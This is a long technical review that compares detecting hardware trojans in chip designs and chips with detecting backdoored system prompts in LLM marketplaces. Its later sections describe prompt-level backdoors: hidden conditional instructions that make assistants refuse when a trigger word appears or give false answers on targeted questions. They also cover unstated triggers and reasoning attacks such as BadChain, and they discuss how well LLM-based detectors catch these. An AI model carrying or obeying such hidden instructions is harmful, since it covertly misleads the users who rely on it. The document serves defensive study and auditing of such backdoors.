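A two-way selector has two data inputs, a and b, and a control input that selects which one reaches the output. Flipping the control input changes the output only when a and b differ. They differ in two of their four combinations, so the control input has a control value of one half. Each data input also has a control value of one half, because it affects the output only when it is selected.

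A trojan can combine the two circuits, for example in a selector that passes the correct signal a until a comparator recognises a particular 32-bit number, and then passes a wrong signal b. An analyst who looked only at the selector's three direct inputs would see nothing unusual. FANCI traces the output back through the gates that feed it, so it counts 34 inputs: a, b and the 32 bits. The control value of a is almost 1, and that of each of the other 33 inputs is 2^-32. The average is therefore about 0.03 and the median is 2^-32, whereas both are one half in a selector without a trojan.

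A full truth table for 34 inputs would have about 17 billion rows, so FANCI tries a fixed number of randomly chosen settings instead. If flipping a bit changes nothing in 10,000 settings, the 3/n rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.03 percent on its control value. A sample of that size is too small to distinguish 2^-32 from zero, but the difference doesn't matter because either value would be suspicious. A logic test fails if it never fires the trigger, whereas FANCI lets the analyst flag a wire for having no effect in the sample.

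FANCI repeats the calculation for the output of every gate in the design and combines each wire's control values into a score. Averaging the values is usually a good way to expose a trigger's wires. For payloads, the tool also uses triviality, which is roughly how often a wire carries the same value. It is normal for a wire to be 0 half the time, but one that is always 0 is completely trivial.

### Honest circuits with low values

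A low control value is a reason to inspect a wire, but it doesn't prove malice. Processors often include a circuit that checks whether the result of a calculation is zero. For a 32-bit result, this circuit outputs 1 only when every bit is 0, so each bit has a control value of 2^-31, the same as in the trojan's comparator. Circuits that recognise a memory address or handle a rare error can have similarly low values.

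Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, accept such false alarms as a drawback of the method. They argue that malicious circuits are usually stealthy, but that harmless ones can be too. If so, the wires FANCI flags should include the trojan along with some harmless logic. On a large design the list can run to hundreds of gates, and a person has to work out what each one is for.

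The argument also assumes that the buyer tests the core. If customers never checked a core against its specification, the vendor would have no reason to make a trojan stealthy, and FANCI does not look for trojans that are often active.

### The 2013 red-team exercise

Early tests of FANCI used public collections of known trojans. In the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, research groups from several continents tried to hide new ones from FANCI. The attackers could choose or invent the designs, so the defenders at Columbia had not seen some of them before. Each submission contained exactly one trojan. It had to consist of digital logic, which ruled out analog triggers.

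The original rules limited designs to 10,000 gates and required source code and a specification, but the organisers relaxed them and accepted larger designs, some without source code or a specification. The defenders had about three days to run FANCI, and they spent about an hour per design checking the results by hand. An attacker who avoided detection earned one point for a frequently active backdoor and up to five for one that even thorough testing would miss.

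FANCI detected every stealthy backdoor. One of them, from the University of Central Florida, was triggered by a 66-bit code. Each bit of such a code has a control value of 2^-65, and Waksman and colleagues found the 66-input AND gate easy to notice. FANCI also detected all three backdoors from a New York University team, although two of them needed considerable manual analysis.

FANCI caught only a few of the frequently active backdoors. Waksman and colleagues had expected this, because a trigger that fires often has a larger effect on the circuit and so a higher control value. Ordinary testing is better at finding these backdoors. For example, a trigger that fires on one random input in 1,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never firing in 10,000 random inputs. The researchers therefore recommended using FANCI together with testing, and advised testers not to neglect signals such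 as reset.

Human readers sometimes noticed tampering that FANCI missed. One team hid a frequently active backdoor in a cipher circuit, and FANCI did not easily detect it. The circuit's structure was so odd that the tampering was obvious to anyone reading the list of gates, although that reader would still have had trouble identifying the payload.

The exercise included no clean designs, so it gives no false alarm rate for them. The defenders knew that each design contained one backdoor and could keep looking until they found it, whereas a buyer has to decide when to stop without knowing whether there is anything to find. The defenders also ran out of time on some of the larger designs and analysed them only in part, although FANCI's running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the code.

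Faruque and colleagues note that later researchers built trojans that this kind of analysis missed. FANCI's developers had never presented it as sufficient by itself, and combining it with testing, as they advised, still makes an attacker's task harder. But their advice predates the newer trojans, so it does not directly address them.

### VeriTrust

*VeriTrust*, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong also published in 2013, starts from the buyer's tests, whereas FANCI needs no test inputs from the buyer. They reason that someone would have noticed if a trojan had fired during testing, so the malicious behaviour must lie among the input combinations that the tests never produced.

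The tool records which combinations occurred at each signal of interest. It then treats the rest as "don't cares", meaning the circuit may output anything for them, and checks whether the signal still depends on all of its inputs. An input it no longer depends on is suspicious, because that input affects the circuit only in situations the tests never reached.

In the paper's example, an honest circuit outputs 1 when inputs d₁ and d₂ are both 1. The infected version has two more inputs, t₁ and t₂. When both of those are 1, the circuit outputs 1 only if d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1. The four inputs have 16 combinations, and t₁ and t₂ are both 1 in four of them. If the tests never produced those four, VeriTrust can ignore them. In the other twelve, the output matches the honest circuit's, so t₁ and t₂ are redundant and the tool flags them.

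Control values would not reveal much in an example this small. Flipping t₁ changes the output only when t₂ and d₂ are both 1, which is true in two of the eight settings of the other inputs, so the control value of t₁ is one quarter, hardly lower than in an ordinary selector. FANCI would have to trace t₁ and t₂ back to whatever makes them rare, whereas VeriTrust only requires that they were never both 1 during the tests.

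The researchers inserted 33 trojans, from Trust-Hub and published papers, into an open processor design that came with 17 test programs. VeriTrust detected all 33. An earlier method by Hicks and colleagues, which looks for pairs of signals that stay equal throughout testing, missed four of the nine trojans inserted at gate level. VeriTrust increased test time by about 35 percent.

The perfect score is weaker evidence of how VeriTrust would perform against future attackers, because all 33 trojans had inputs that served only as triggers, which is the feature VeriTrust looks for. The method also depends on honest tests that cover the core's normal behaviour well. If a legitimate function never runs during testing, its inputs look redundant too, and VeriTrust lists them as suspects. The list shrank as the researchers ran more tests, but they did not measure a false alarm rate on clean designs.

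### Language models that read circuit code

FANCI and VeriTrust do not use names, comments or the apparent purpose of the code. Since late 2024, several groups have used language models to review the code as a human would. This requires no clean copy of the core, though the researchers usually give the models examples or descriptions of known trojans.

Faruque and colleagues gave three models 14 infected designs made from a memory controller, a communications circuit and an encryption core. The originals were short, between 52 and 768 lines. The models also received a list of warning signs, such as suspicious counters and unusual comparisons. The researchers renamed variables, added redundant logic and restructured the designs without changing their function, to check that the models were not just recalling published code.

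Gemini 1.5 Pro found all 14 trojans before and after the changes. GPT-4o missed two after the changes, and so did Llama 3.1, which also reported six trojans that did not exist. The models were much better at detecting a trojan than at identifying its parts. In the altered code, GPT-4o was right about 86 percent of the lines it labelled as part of a trigger, but only 20 percent of those it labelled as part of a payload. All 14 designs were infected, so the study did not measure how often the models raise false alarms on clean designs.

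In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test that did include clean code. They started with about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 write four infected versions of each, one per kind of damage, such as leaking information or slowing the circuit. A program then removed comments and variable names that gave the trojans away. The test set had 4,407 pieces of code, about a fifth of them clean.

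Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of detecting trojans in circuit code. In one, they asked GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini whether the code contained a trojan. In the other, a model trained on circuit code turned each piece into a list of numbers, and a separate classifier learned from labelled examples which lists belonged to infected code.

They report precision and recall instead of a false alarm rate, but the rate follows from those figures and the makeup of the test set. With four infected items for every clean one,

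false alarm rate ≈ 4 × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

GPT-4o had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.99, which gives a false alarm rate of about 4 percent. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 2 to 6 percent. The table gives results from both studies.

| Study | Detector | Detection rate (%) | False alarm rate on clean code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruque and colleagues, altered code | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | Not measured |
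| Faruque and colleagues, altered code | GPT-4o | 86 | Not measured |
| Faruque and colleagues, altered code | Llama 3.1 | 86 | Not measured |
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 85 | About 7 |
| Xiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 94 | About 4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Trained classifiers | 99 to 100 | About 4 to 8 |

Training reduced the number of missed trojans but did not clearly reduce false alarms. GPT-4o's false alarm rate of 4 percent would be a burden in practice. If one piece of code in 1,000 contained a trojan, the model would flag about 40 clean pieces for every infected one.

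The trained classifiers may also have done well partly because Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write all the trojans. A classifier could have learned patterns typical of GPT-4.1's code along with the signs of a trojan, and a human attacker might write differently. However, the general-purpose models in both studies date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

A reviewer with limited time may find a ranking more useful than a verdict. Xiao and colleagues also scored individual lines, using the lines around each one as context, and found that the trojan lines consistently ranked in the top 3 to 5 percent. In a core of 10,000 lines, the reviewer would have 300 to 500 lines to read first.

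Other results are harder to compare. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* describes PEARL, a University of Missouri system that gives language models a few examples and asks them to explain why they consider a passage malicious. A success rate is of limited use to a buyer without the false alarm rate. In *Hybrid Structural and Semantic Analysis for RTL-Level Hardware Trojan Detection*, Dey, Mandal and colleagues (2026) had a small open model read plain-language summaries of a circuit's structure. They combined its suspicion score with a measure of how abnormal the structure was, but tested the method only on AES circuits from Trust-Hub.

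The task is harder once software has converted the code into a netlist, because the conversion discards much of what a reader relies on. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports on a contest in which teams had to find trojans in netlists without a golden chip. The organisers supplied labelled examples of infected and clean netlists. On hidden test cases, a detector based on BERT, an early language model, located the trojan gates only moderately well. The paper's method, LoRD, had near-perfect scores on both infected and clean designs.

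Attackers can use language models too. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), trojans generated by TrojanGYM evaded detection 83 percent of the time when tested against classifiers that treat a circuit as a graph of connected gates. The survey also finds that current language-model tools do not account for which vendor supplied which part of a chip. A buyer who combines cores from several vendors therefore cannot yet rely on these tools to judge what one vendor's core should be allowed to do to another's.

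### Why influence is harder to compute for a prompt

Language models can read both circuit code and prompts. FANCI's calculation is harder to apply to prompts because it relies on an exact definition of what each part does, which a core's code provides for every gate and a prompt lacks. Two analysts using different software will compute the same control value for the same wire, and neither needs the vendor's cooperation or a finished chip.

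A prompt's effect depends on the model that processes it. Pham and Le's attack, for example, worked much better on GPT-4o-mini than on GPT-4.1-nano. An auditor who measured a sentence's influence on one model might therefore get a different result after the provider updated that model.

The nearest counterpart to flipping an input is to delete or reword a sentence in a system prompt and see whether the answer changes. A sentence that states a hidden condition should behave much like the bits of a comparator, making almost no difference to the answers to most questions. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues on customised assistants partly support this. The hidden instruction barely affected GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary film reviews, but in the spam task it clearly reduced Claude 3's accuracy on ordinary messages. An auditor who looked only for sentences with little effect could have missed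 the spam instruction.

Many legitimate sentences also have little effect on most questions. A tutor's prompt may include an instruction not to write essays, which matters only when a student asks for one. An instruction about what to do if a user mentions self-harm might affect fewer than one conversation in 1,000, yet it could be the most important sentence in the prompt. A person can usually see what such a sentence is for, just as an engineer can recognise the processor's check for zero.

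The comparison is even weaker when no sentence states the trigger, as in Pham and Le's Doppler prompt. FANCI can flag a specific wire, but an auditor may find no single sentence to flag in such a prompt.

### Measuring the influence of each sentence

Boix-Adsera and Tessler published an equation that can be used to measure influence when there is no trusted copy. It predicts the odds of one answer against another from one term for each sentence in the prompt. The influence of rewording a sentence is the difference between its terms under the two wordings. Unlike a control value, this measure can detect an effect too small to change the answer.

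The same influence can change a model's answer to one question but not to another. Suppose rewording a sentence multiplies the odds of a false answer by five, and the model always gives the likelier of two answers. If the odds of the false answer were 1 to 1,000 on the first question, they rise to 1 to 200 and the model still answers correctly. If they were 1 to 2 on the second, they rise to 5 to 2 and the model gives the false answer. A test that recorded only changed answers would detect the influence only on the second question, even though it multiplied the odds equally on both.

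To use this measure, an auditor has to choose a question and two possible answers. Boix-Adsera and Tessler had these because they designed the experiments, but an auditor looking for a poisoned prompt usually doesn't. Someone analysing a circuit core does not need to guess which input setting the attacker chose, because a control value covers every setting of a wire's inputs.

The equation is also only an approximation, and some of the variation it leaves unexplained may come from interactions between sentences. If either of two sentences is enough to produce a false answer, deleting one at a time will not change the answer. An auditor could delete sentences in combination, but a 20-sentence prompt has more than a million combinations, and the auditor would have to run each one on every question of interest.

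Attention weights are cheaper to collect, since the model computes them anyway, but they do not measure how much a sentence changes the answer.

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these measures can find hidden conditions in marketplace prompts. There are therefore no detection or false alarm rates to compare with those for circuit code, and no evidence on how little influence a sentence must have before an auditor should worry about it.

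## Finding chip trojans without a known-good chip

An analyst can read the code of a soft core, but a buyer who measures finished chips usually needs a clean chip for comparison. Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor point out that there may not be one, because the foundry may have infected every chip it made. They proposed putting sensors in the free space on each chip so that an inspector could check it without a clean chip. Other researchers have looked for a reference that needs no extra sensors.

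### Comparing a chip with itself

Narasimhan, Wang and colleagues (2011) proposed temporal self-referencing in *TeSR*. The method compares a chip's current with its own current at an earlier time. Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues (2017) developed the idea further in *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise*. The approach suits a buyer who trusts the design but not the foundry.

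The inspector takes the chip through a fixed sequence of states, where a state is the contents of the chip's memory elements, and records the average current in each clock cycle. The inspector then uses other inputs to return the chip to its starting state and repeats the sequence. The genuine circuit does the same work both times. A trojan with its own memory, such as a counter, has probably changed state since the first run, so it draws a different current in the second.

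The four parts of a power measurement described earlier show why this removes process variation. Subtracting the second run of chip i from the first gives

xᵢ₁(t) − xᵢ₂(t) = [eᵢ₁(t) − eᵢ₂(t)] + [τᵢ₁(t) − τᵢ₂(t)]

The normal signal s and the process variation vᵢ are the same in both runs, so they cancel. For example, a chip that draws 2 milliwatts more than its neighbours does so in both runs. Only the measurement noise e and any change in the trojan's contribution τ remain, and averaging reduces the noise.

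Hoque and colleagues simulated a processor's arithmetic unit of about 20,000 gates and added counters of different sizes. Process variation changed the current by 1.6 milliamperes. Conventional calibration reduced this to 84 microamperes, low enough to detect counters of more than 14 bits. Self-referencing left 2.8 microamperes of measurement noise, low enough to detect counters of more than two bits. A counter of two bits or fewer would fill up within four cycles, so ordinary logic testing should expose it.

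Another test used a small processor on three FPGA chips, one of them infected with an 8-bit counter. The current differed between runs by microamperes on the two clean chips and by milliamperes on the infected one. Three chips are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

### Which trojans cancel out

Self-referencing works even if every chip has the same trojan and the payload stays inactive during the test. But the trojan must draw different current in the two runs. The two-gate trojan described earlier has no memory, so it draws the same current each time the inputs are repeated, and the subtraction cancels it out. Hoque and colleagues recommend logic testing for trojans of this kind.

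A counter can also go undetected if it happens to have the same value each time the inspector restarts the sequence. A 3-bit counter repeats every eight cycles, so restarting every 16 cycles would miss it. Hoque and colleagues therefore advise returning to the starting state by paths of different lengths, ideally with no common factor.

A trojan is harder to detect if it activates only after an exact series of inputs and resets after any wrong one. It spends nearly all its time in its first state, so both runs look alike. The researchers suggest that the designer add a test mode that freezes the chip's own memory. The inspector applies each input for three consecutive cycles. The genuine circuit has finished switching by the second cycle, so any further switching current points to memory that the designer did not put there. The inspector still has to find an input that moves the trojan out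 of its first state, and the designer has to include the test mode before the design goes to the foundry.

### Simulated chips and untrusted peers

In *Hardware Trojan detection through golden chip-free statistical side-channel fingerprinting*, Liu, Huang and Makris (2014) replaced known-good chips with a trusted simulation model that predicts the measurements clean chips should give. The inspector matches the model to the actual production run using process control monitors, which are small test structures on the chip or in the strips between chips on a wafer. Statistical modelling then fills in the rare but legitimate extremes that a limited number of simulated chips would miss.

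This baseline was almost as effective as one learned from golden chips when tested on measurements from two infected versions of a wireless encryption chip. Measurements are stronger evidence than simulation alone, but these cover only one chip design. The buyer also needs an accurate simulation and must trust the monitors, which the foundry makes. *LASCA*, which later applied a similar idea to delays, argues that a trojan has to be large to change power consumption noticeably.

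Another option is to compare chips with each other without assuming that any of them is clean. In *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*, Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) sent a steady radio signal at a circuit and measured the reflection. Switching transistors change the circuit's impedance, which changes the reflected signal. A dormant trojan also changes the signal. Software then grouped chips with similar reflections.

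The researchers loaded 100 FPGA boards at random with clean or infected circuits. The software grouped all of them correctly for nine dormant trojans from Trust-Hub, even when the researchers shrank the trigger to 0.19 percent of the circuit. The inspector can't tell from the grouping which group is infected, so he or she has to take apart one chip from each. With two groups, this destroys two chips instead of 100. If the foundry infected every chip, there will be only one group, and the chip the inspector takes apart will contain the trojan.

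### Clustering the emissions of a single chip

In February 2026, Mahsa Tahghigh and Hassan Salmani of Howard University published *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, which describes a method that needs neither a second chip nor the chip's design. The method relies on the trojan being active during some measurements and inactive during others, which should split the electromagnetic traces from one chip into two groups.

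Tahghigh and Salmani tested the method on an FPGA running AES encryption. They measured at 64 positions over the chip to find where the encryption circuit emitted most strongly, fixed a small probe there and recorded 500 million samples a second. Each encryption produced one trace, and a typical experiment had 1,000 traces.

They then reduced each trace to a single number:

1. A wavelet transform turns the trace into a picture of how much energy it has at each frequency and moment.
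2. VGG-16, a neural network developed for recognising images, converts the picture into 25,088 numbers, which averaging reduces to 512.
3. Principal component analysis finds the main patterns of variation among the traces and keeps enough of them to account for 90 percent of the variation. This took between 64 and 87 patterns.
4. A weighted sum combines the amounts of these patterns in the trace, giving more weight to patterns that account for more variation.

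A program next fits one or more bell curves to the 1,000 resulting numbers. It treats the largest cluster as normal behaviour and computes

β = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)

where N is the number of traces and rᵢ is the probability that trace i belongs to the largest cluster. If 950 traces clearly belong to it and 50 clearly do not, β is 0.05.

A chip counts as suspicious if β is at least 0.20 and several curves fit the data better than one by at least 10 points of ΔBIC, a statistical score that penalises extra curves. A β of 0.30 or more counts as high confidence. If β is between 0.20 and 0.30, the rule also requires either well-separated clusters or consistent results under different settings.

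The table gives the results. Separation is the distance between the centres of the two clusters, measured in typical cluster widths.

| Circuit | β | ΔBIC | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 0 | −19 | 0 |
| Leaks the key after a series of inputs | 0.50 | 2,760 | 10.5 |
| Leaks the key, active in two periods | 0.40 | 3,251 | 10.3 |
| Disables encryption on one input | 0.21 | 194 | 3.2 |
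| Disables encryption on any of several inputs | 0.35 | 135 | 3.0 |

The rule classified all five circuits correctly, but the trojans were active much more often than a real one would be. The researchers knew the triggers and supplied them, and the first trojan stayed on for about half the experiment. Tahghigh and Salmani expect a triggered trojan to appear in only 2 to 5 percent of traces. At that rate, β would be about 0.02 to 0.05, and their rule would classify the chip as trojan-free.

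The trojan that disables encryption on one input barely met the threshold, possibly by accident. According to the published schedule, its trigger was present in 106 of 1,000 rounds, or about 11 percent, but β was 21 percent, so about half of the second cluster seems to have been ordinary traces. A cleaner separation of the same data would have brought β below 20 percent.

The experiment included only one clean circuit, so it does not show how often the rule would raise a false alarm. AES does much the same work in every encryption, but a chip that legitimately switches between two tasks might produce two clusters even without a trojan.

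### Trojans that are always on

If a trojan is active in every trace, the February method finds a single cluster and passes the chip. Two related studies deal with this case by analysing the same emissions at different time scales.

Tahghigh and Salmani (January 2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, recorded 500 electromagnetic traces from an AES circuit with a trojan that constantly leaked the key, and 500 without the trojan. They cut the traces into windows of several lengths and computed the frequencies in each window. For each length, they counted how many bell curves were needed to describe the frequencies that stayed stable. They expected this count to vary with window length in a clean circuit, because short and long windows pick out different phases of the circuit's work. They expected it to vary less with a trojan,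 because the trojan's signal is steady.

The clean circuit's count was highest for short windows and fell as the windows got longer. The infected circuit's count was lower and stayed near three over much of the range. The researchers compared how the two counts changed and set no threshold. An inspector with one chip of unknown status has only one of those counts, so can't make this comparison.

The March follow-up, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026), makes this problem clearer. Tahghigh and Salmani tested a similar key-leaking trojan and a second trojan, a 101-gate ring oscillator that ran independently of the encryption. This time they capped the number of curves at ten. The key-leaking trojan's count stayed near the cap, although in January a trojan derived from the same Trust-Hub circuit had reduced the count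 to about three. The ring oscillator's count fell gradually as the windows lengthened, as the clean circuit's had in January.

Differences in setup may explain the reversal. Tahghigh and Salmani accept that the count alone is not enough, and in March they added two measures: how often the count reached the cap, and how much it varied between runs. The clean circuit's count seldom reached the cap and varied more. Both trends held with the cap at eight or twelve. But they again gave no numerical rule for judging a chip on its own, and they note that the measurements are sensitive to where the probe sits.

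The table summarises what each method needs.

| Method | What the inspector compares | What the inspector must trust or know | Must the trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal self-referencing | One chip at two times | The design | No, but the trojan's current must change between runs |
| Simulation baseline | A chip with simulated chips | The simulation and the process monitors | No, if the dormant trojan draws enough power |
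| Grouping by reflected signal | Chips of the same design | How to recognise a trojan in a dismantled chip | No |
| February 2026 study | Traces from one chip | That the chip's normal work forms one cluster | Yes, in roughly a fifth of traces |
| January and March 2026 studies | The same traces at several time scales | How a clean circuit's pattern changes with scale | No, because the trojan has no trigger |

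### What a prompt can be compared with

Comparing a prompt's answers at two different times would not reveal that it is poisoned. A prompt that responds only to the current question resembles a trojan without memory. It gives the same false answer in both runs, so subtracting one run from the other cancels that answer out. The February method would need the target question to make up about a fifth of the auditor's queries.

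Unlike a chip inspector, a prompt auditor can create a reference for comparison by running the same model without the prompt or with a plain one. Pham and Le used both as baselines. Their plain prompt told the model to expect general-knowledge questions and to answer without explanations.

The bare model was usually a good reference for the target questions. With no system prompt, five of the six open models scored between 82 and 100 on them, far above their scores with a poisoned prompt. However, Pham and Le had selected questions that each model answered correctly under the plain prompt, so the bare model would be less reliable on randomly chosen questions.

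The bare model was a less reliable reference on benign questions, as Qwen2.5-7B's lower score under the harmless prompt showed. The most extreme case was in the free-text version of the targeted test, where DeepSeek-7B scored 43.7 on benign questions with no system prompt, 45.3 with the poisoned prompts and only 1.0 with the harmless one.

### How much honest prompts change answers

Even a system prompt with almost no content measurably changes a model's answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) tries to identify language models from one-word answers. It built profiles of 94 models with no system prompt, then tested 14 of them under two short prompts. Telling a model that it was a helpful assistant lowered the share of correct identifications by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving it a name and a friendly manner lowered it by 9 to 16. With 31 questions asked four times each, the test still identified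 91 to 94 percent of models under these prompts. The paper also warns that a provider can add a system prompt without telling the auditor. A hosted model that appears to have no prompt may therefore not be a neutral reference.

Prompts written for a real task have a larger effect, and its size depends on the kind of question. To help prompt owners detect stolen copies, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, collected 288,000 responses from four models on eight sets of questions. For each set they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt from the same field, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On average, the choice of prompt explained 24.4 percent of the variation. It explained 1.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 42.9 percent on a set of school mathematics problems,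 where prompts affect how a model sets out its reasoning.

This suggests that the bare model is a better reference for questions with short, fixed answers, such as Doppler's nationality. It is a poor reference for advice, explanations or opinions, where an honest prompt can change the reply more. An honest conditional instruction, such as the tutor's rule about essays, would also stand out in this comparison.

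A statistical test does not solve this problem. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes *Prompt Detective*, a method by Levin and colleagues for checking whether a service is using a known prompt. The tester asks the same questions many times under the known prompt and the service's prompt, converts the replies into vectors and compares the two averages. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and compares the averages again. If only 1 shuffle in 100 gives averages as far apart as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. But a significant difference shows only that the prompts are distinct. If the reference is the model with no system prompt, a harmless prompt that works as intended would also produce a significant difference.

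Chen and colleagues' detector also needs a golden reference, which a marketplace buyer lacks. The reference is a set of answers produced by the original prompt and supplied by its owner. With those answers, the detector scored a paraphrase higher than an unrelated prompt about 88 percent of the time when comparing two prompts on the same model.

A buyer could instead compare the suspect prompt with a reworded copy. Pham and Le tried rewording as a defence, using GPT-4o-mini to correct or fully rewrite the poisoned prompts. On two-option questions, correction lowered DeepSeek-7B's score for giving the attacker's answer only from 58.9 to 55.8. A full rewrite lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 73.0 to 64.3, still well above the 51.3 it scored with no prompt. The change on benign questions could be much larger. Qwen2.5-7B's score on benign free-text questions fell from 41.6 to 22.8 after a full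 rewrite.

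## Language models that read prompts for conditional instructions

An auditor who has a prompt's text can ask a language model to check it for hidden instructions. As with circuit code, this requires no clean copy. The method depends on the text stating the trigger condition, so it offers little protection against an unstated trigger like the one in the Doppler prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with models that are now long out of date, but their results show a false-alarm problem that a better model would not automatically solve.

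### One instruction in 198 prompts

OpenAI says that people and automated tools review every GPT before publication. Zhang and colleagues doubt that people can do much of this work, since an adult reads only 170 to 280 words a minute. At that speed, one full-time reader would need roughly 30 to 50 years to read three million prompts of 357 words, the length of one of their examples. A large company could hire 50 readers, but looking for a hidden sentence takes longer than ordinary reading. Automated checks can also miss hidden instructions, because they mainly look for harmful content, and a hidden instruction can change the answer to a harmless task.

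The researchers collected 198 real prompts from the GPT Store and added the same instruction to each, telling the assistant to refuse to help whenever a message contained a particular nonsense word. They also tried a hidden instruction of this kind in a real writing assistant, which then refused 85 percent of the messages containing the word. The quality of its summaries barely changed, scoring 0.372 with the instruction and 0.374 without it on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

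Four language models then judged the intent of each prompt as a whole. GPT-4 caught 168 of the 198 poisoned prompts (84.8 percent) but also flagged 50 of the 198 original prompts. GPT-3.5 flagged the same number of original prompts and caught fewer than half of the poisoned ones. The table gives these results and those of a second test, in which the models looked for suspicious sentences.

| Model | Whole prompt: detection rate (%) | Whole prompt: false alarm rate (%) | By sentence: detection rate (%) | By sentence: false alarm rate (%) |
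|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 64.1 | 47.0 | 69.7 | 13.2 |
| Mistral | 52.5 | 21.7 | 72.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 25.3 | 100 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 25.3 | 100 | 7.7 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the whole-prompt test as an estimate of the upper bound on detection. They assumed that the platform already knew the hidden instruction and that attackers would reuse it, which is the best case for a platform. A real platform would not know the wording in advance, so it should expect to catch fewer poisoned prompts with the same model and method. The bound does not apply to other methods, and the second test exceeded it.

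### Reading sentence by sentence

A single hidden sentence has little effect on the overall purpose of a long prompt. When the researchers had GPT-4 analyse the intent of a 1,084-word prompt, it identified the purpose as promoting an AI company and did not detect the hidden instruction. In the second test, they therefore had the models check whether any sentence was meant to manipulate the output under certain conditions, much as FANCI examines a circuit one wire at a time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both detected all 198 poisoned prompts. Part of the improvement may have come from telling the models what kind of instruction to look for.

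For 198 detections without a miss, the 3/n rule gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.5 percent on the miss rate. But all 198 prompts contained the same instruction, so the result shows that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could find that instruction in many different prompts. It is much weaker evidence of how they would handle an instruction with different wording or a different kind of condition.

Honest prompts also contain conditions, such as the tutor's rule about essays or an order to refuse if a user asks to see the instructions. A model could reasonably flag these sentences because they change the output under certain conditions, and they may account for some of the false alarms. The false alarm rates also rest on the assumption that the original store prompts were clean.

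Conditions are easier to find in code than in prompts, because code has to follow the grammar of a programming language, while the author of a prompt can express a condition in any way that the model understands. Fogel and colleagues propose that platforms scan chat templates, the small programs that arrange text for a model, for structural signs of hidden logic. A scanner following their rules would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation.

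The false alarm rates in the sentence test are also hard to interpret. In a test of 198 clean prompts, 11 false alarms would give a rate of 5.6 percent and 12 would give 6.1 percent, so GPT-3.5's rate of 5.8 percent cannot come from 198 prompts. The other three rates in that column do not fit a total of 198 either, although all the detection rates do. Zhang and colleagues may have counted false alarms per sentence instead of per prompt. If so, the share of clean prompts with at least one false alarm would be much higher, about 70 percent for GPT-3.5 if each prompt had 20 sentences and errors were independent.

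### Three hundred poisoned prompts among three million

Zhang and colleagues treat 5.8 percent as a rate per assistant. At that rate, the check would falsely flag 174,000 of three million GPTs, and they conclude that this makes it impractical.

The share of flags that are correct (the precision) depends on how many prompts are malicious:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of prompts that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. No one knows π for the GPT Store. Suppose that 300 of the three million prompts are malicious (π = 0.0001) and that the check catches all of them. The check would flag about 174,300 prompts, and about one in 580 of those would be malicious, a precision of 0.17 percent. With GPT-4's results from the whole-prompt test, the check would catch about 254 of the 300 and raise about 759,000 false alarms, so only about one flag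 in 3,000 would be correct.

The check would still save a lot of work. Reviewing the 174,300 flagged prompts at two minutes each would take one person about 5,800 hours, or three years of full-time work, far less than reading every prompt. But the reviewer's task is harder than in the Bochum chip experiment, where reviewers could often dismiss a false alarm by looking at a picture of the cell. A prompt reviewer has to decide whether a conditional sentence has an honest purpose, and would see hundreds of honest ones for every malicious one.

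The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half the flags to be correct. To show such a rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to run about 30,000 clean prompts without a false alarm, about 150 times as many as in the 2024 test.

Reducing false alarms can also make a check miss more attacks. *CourtGuard* (2025) describes a prompt-injection detector that imitates a trial. One model writes an argument that a text is harmless, another writes an argument that it is an attack, and a third classifies the text. The detector raised fewer false alarms than a single model acting as judge, but it generally detected attacks less well. A platform could accept some extra misses if its reviewers were overwhelmed, whereas a user checking one prompt before relying on it for medical advice would probably prefer the false alarms.

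### The 2026 retest

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work with GPT-5.4 in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*. They gave the model a full set of instructions and asked it to label the set as either containing a potential backdoor or not. The poisoned prompts included the three types that Zhang and colleagues designed, in which the trigger is a word, a sentence structure or a topic. Two other types, BadChain and DarkMind, interfere with a model's step-by-step reasoning on arithmetic problems.

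GPT-5.4 caught every case of the three older attack types but missed 20 percent of the cases for each of the two reasoning attacks. It raised no false alarms on the clean versions of the prompts.

These figures appear to rest on very few prompts. Chen and colleagues do not say how many they used, but they ran each test five times, and every rate they report for GPT-5.4 is a multiple of 20 percent. Using one prompt of each type, read five times, would produce this pattern. In that case, a miss rate of 20 percent means that GPT-5.4 overlooked one prompt in one of its five readings.

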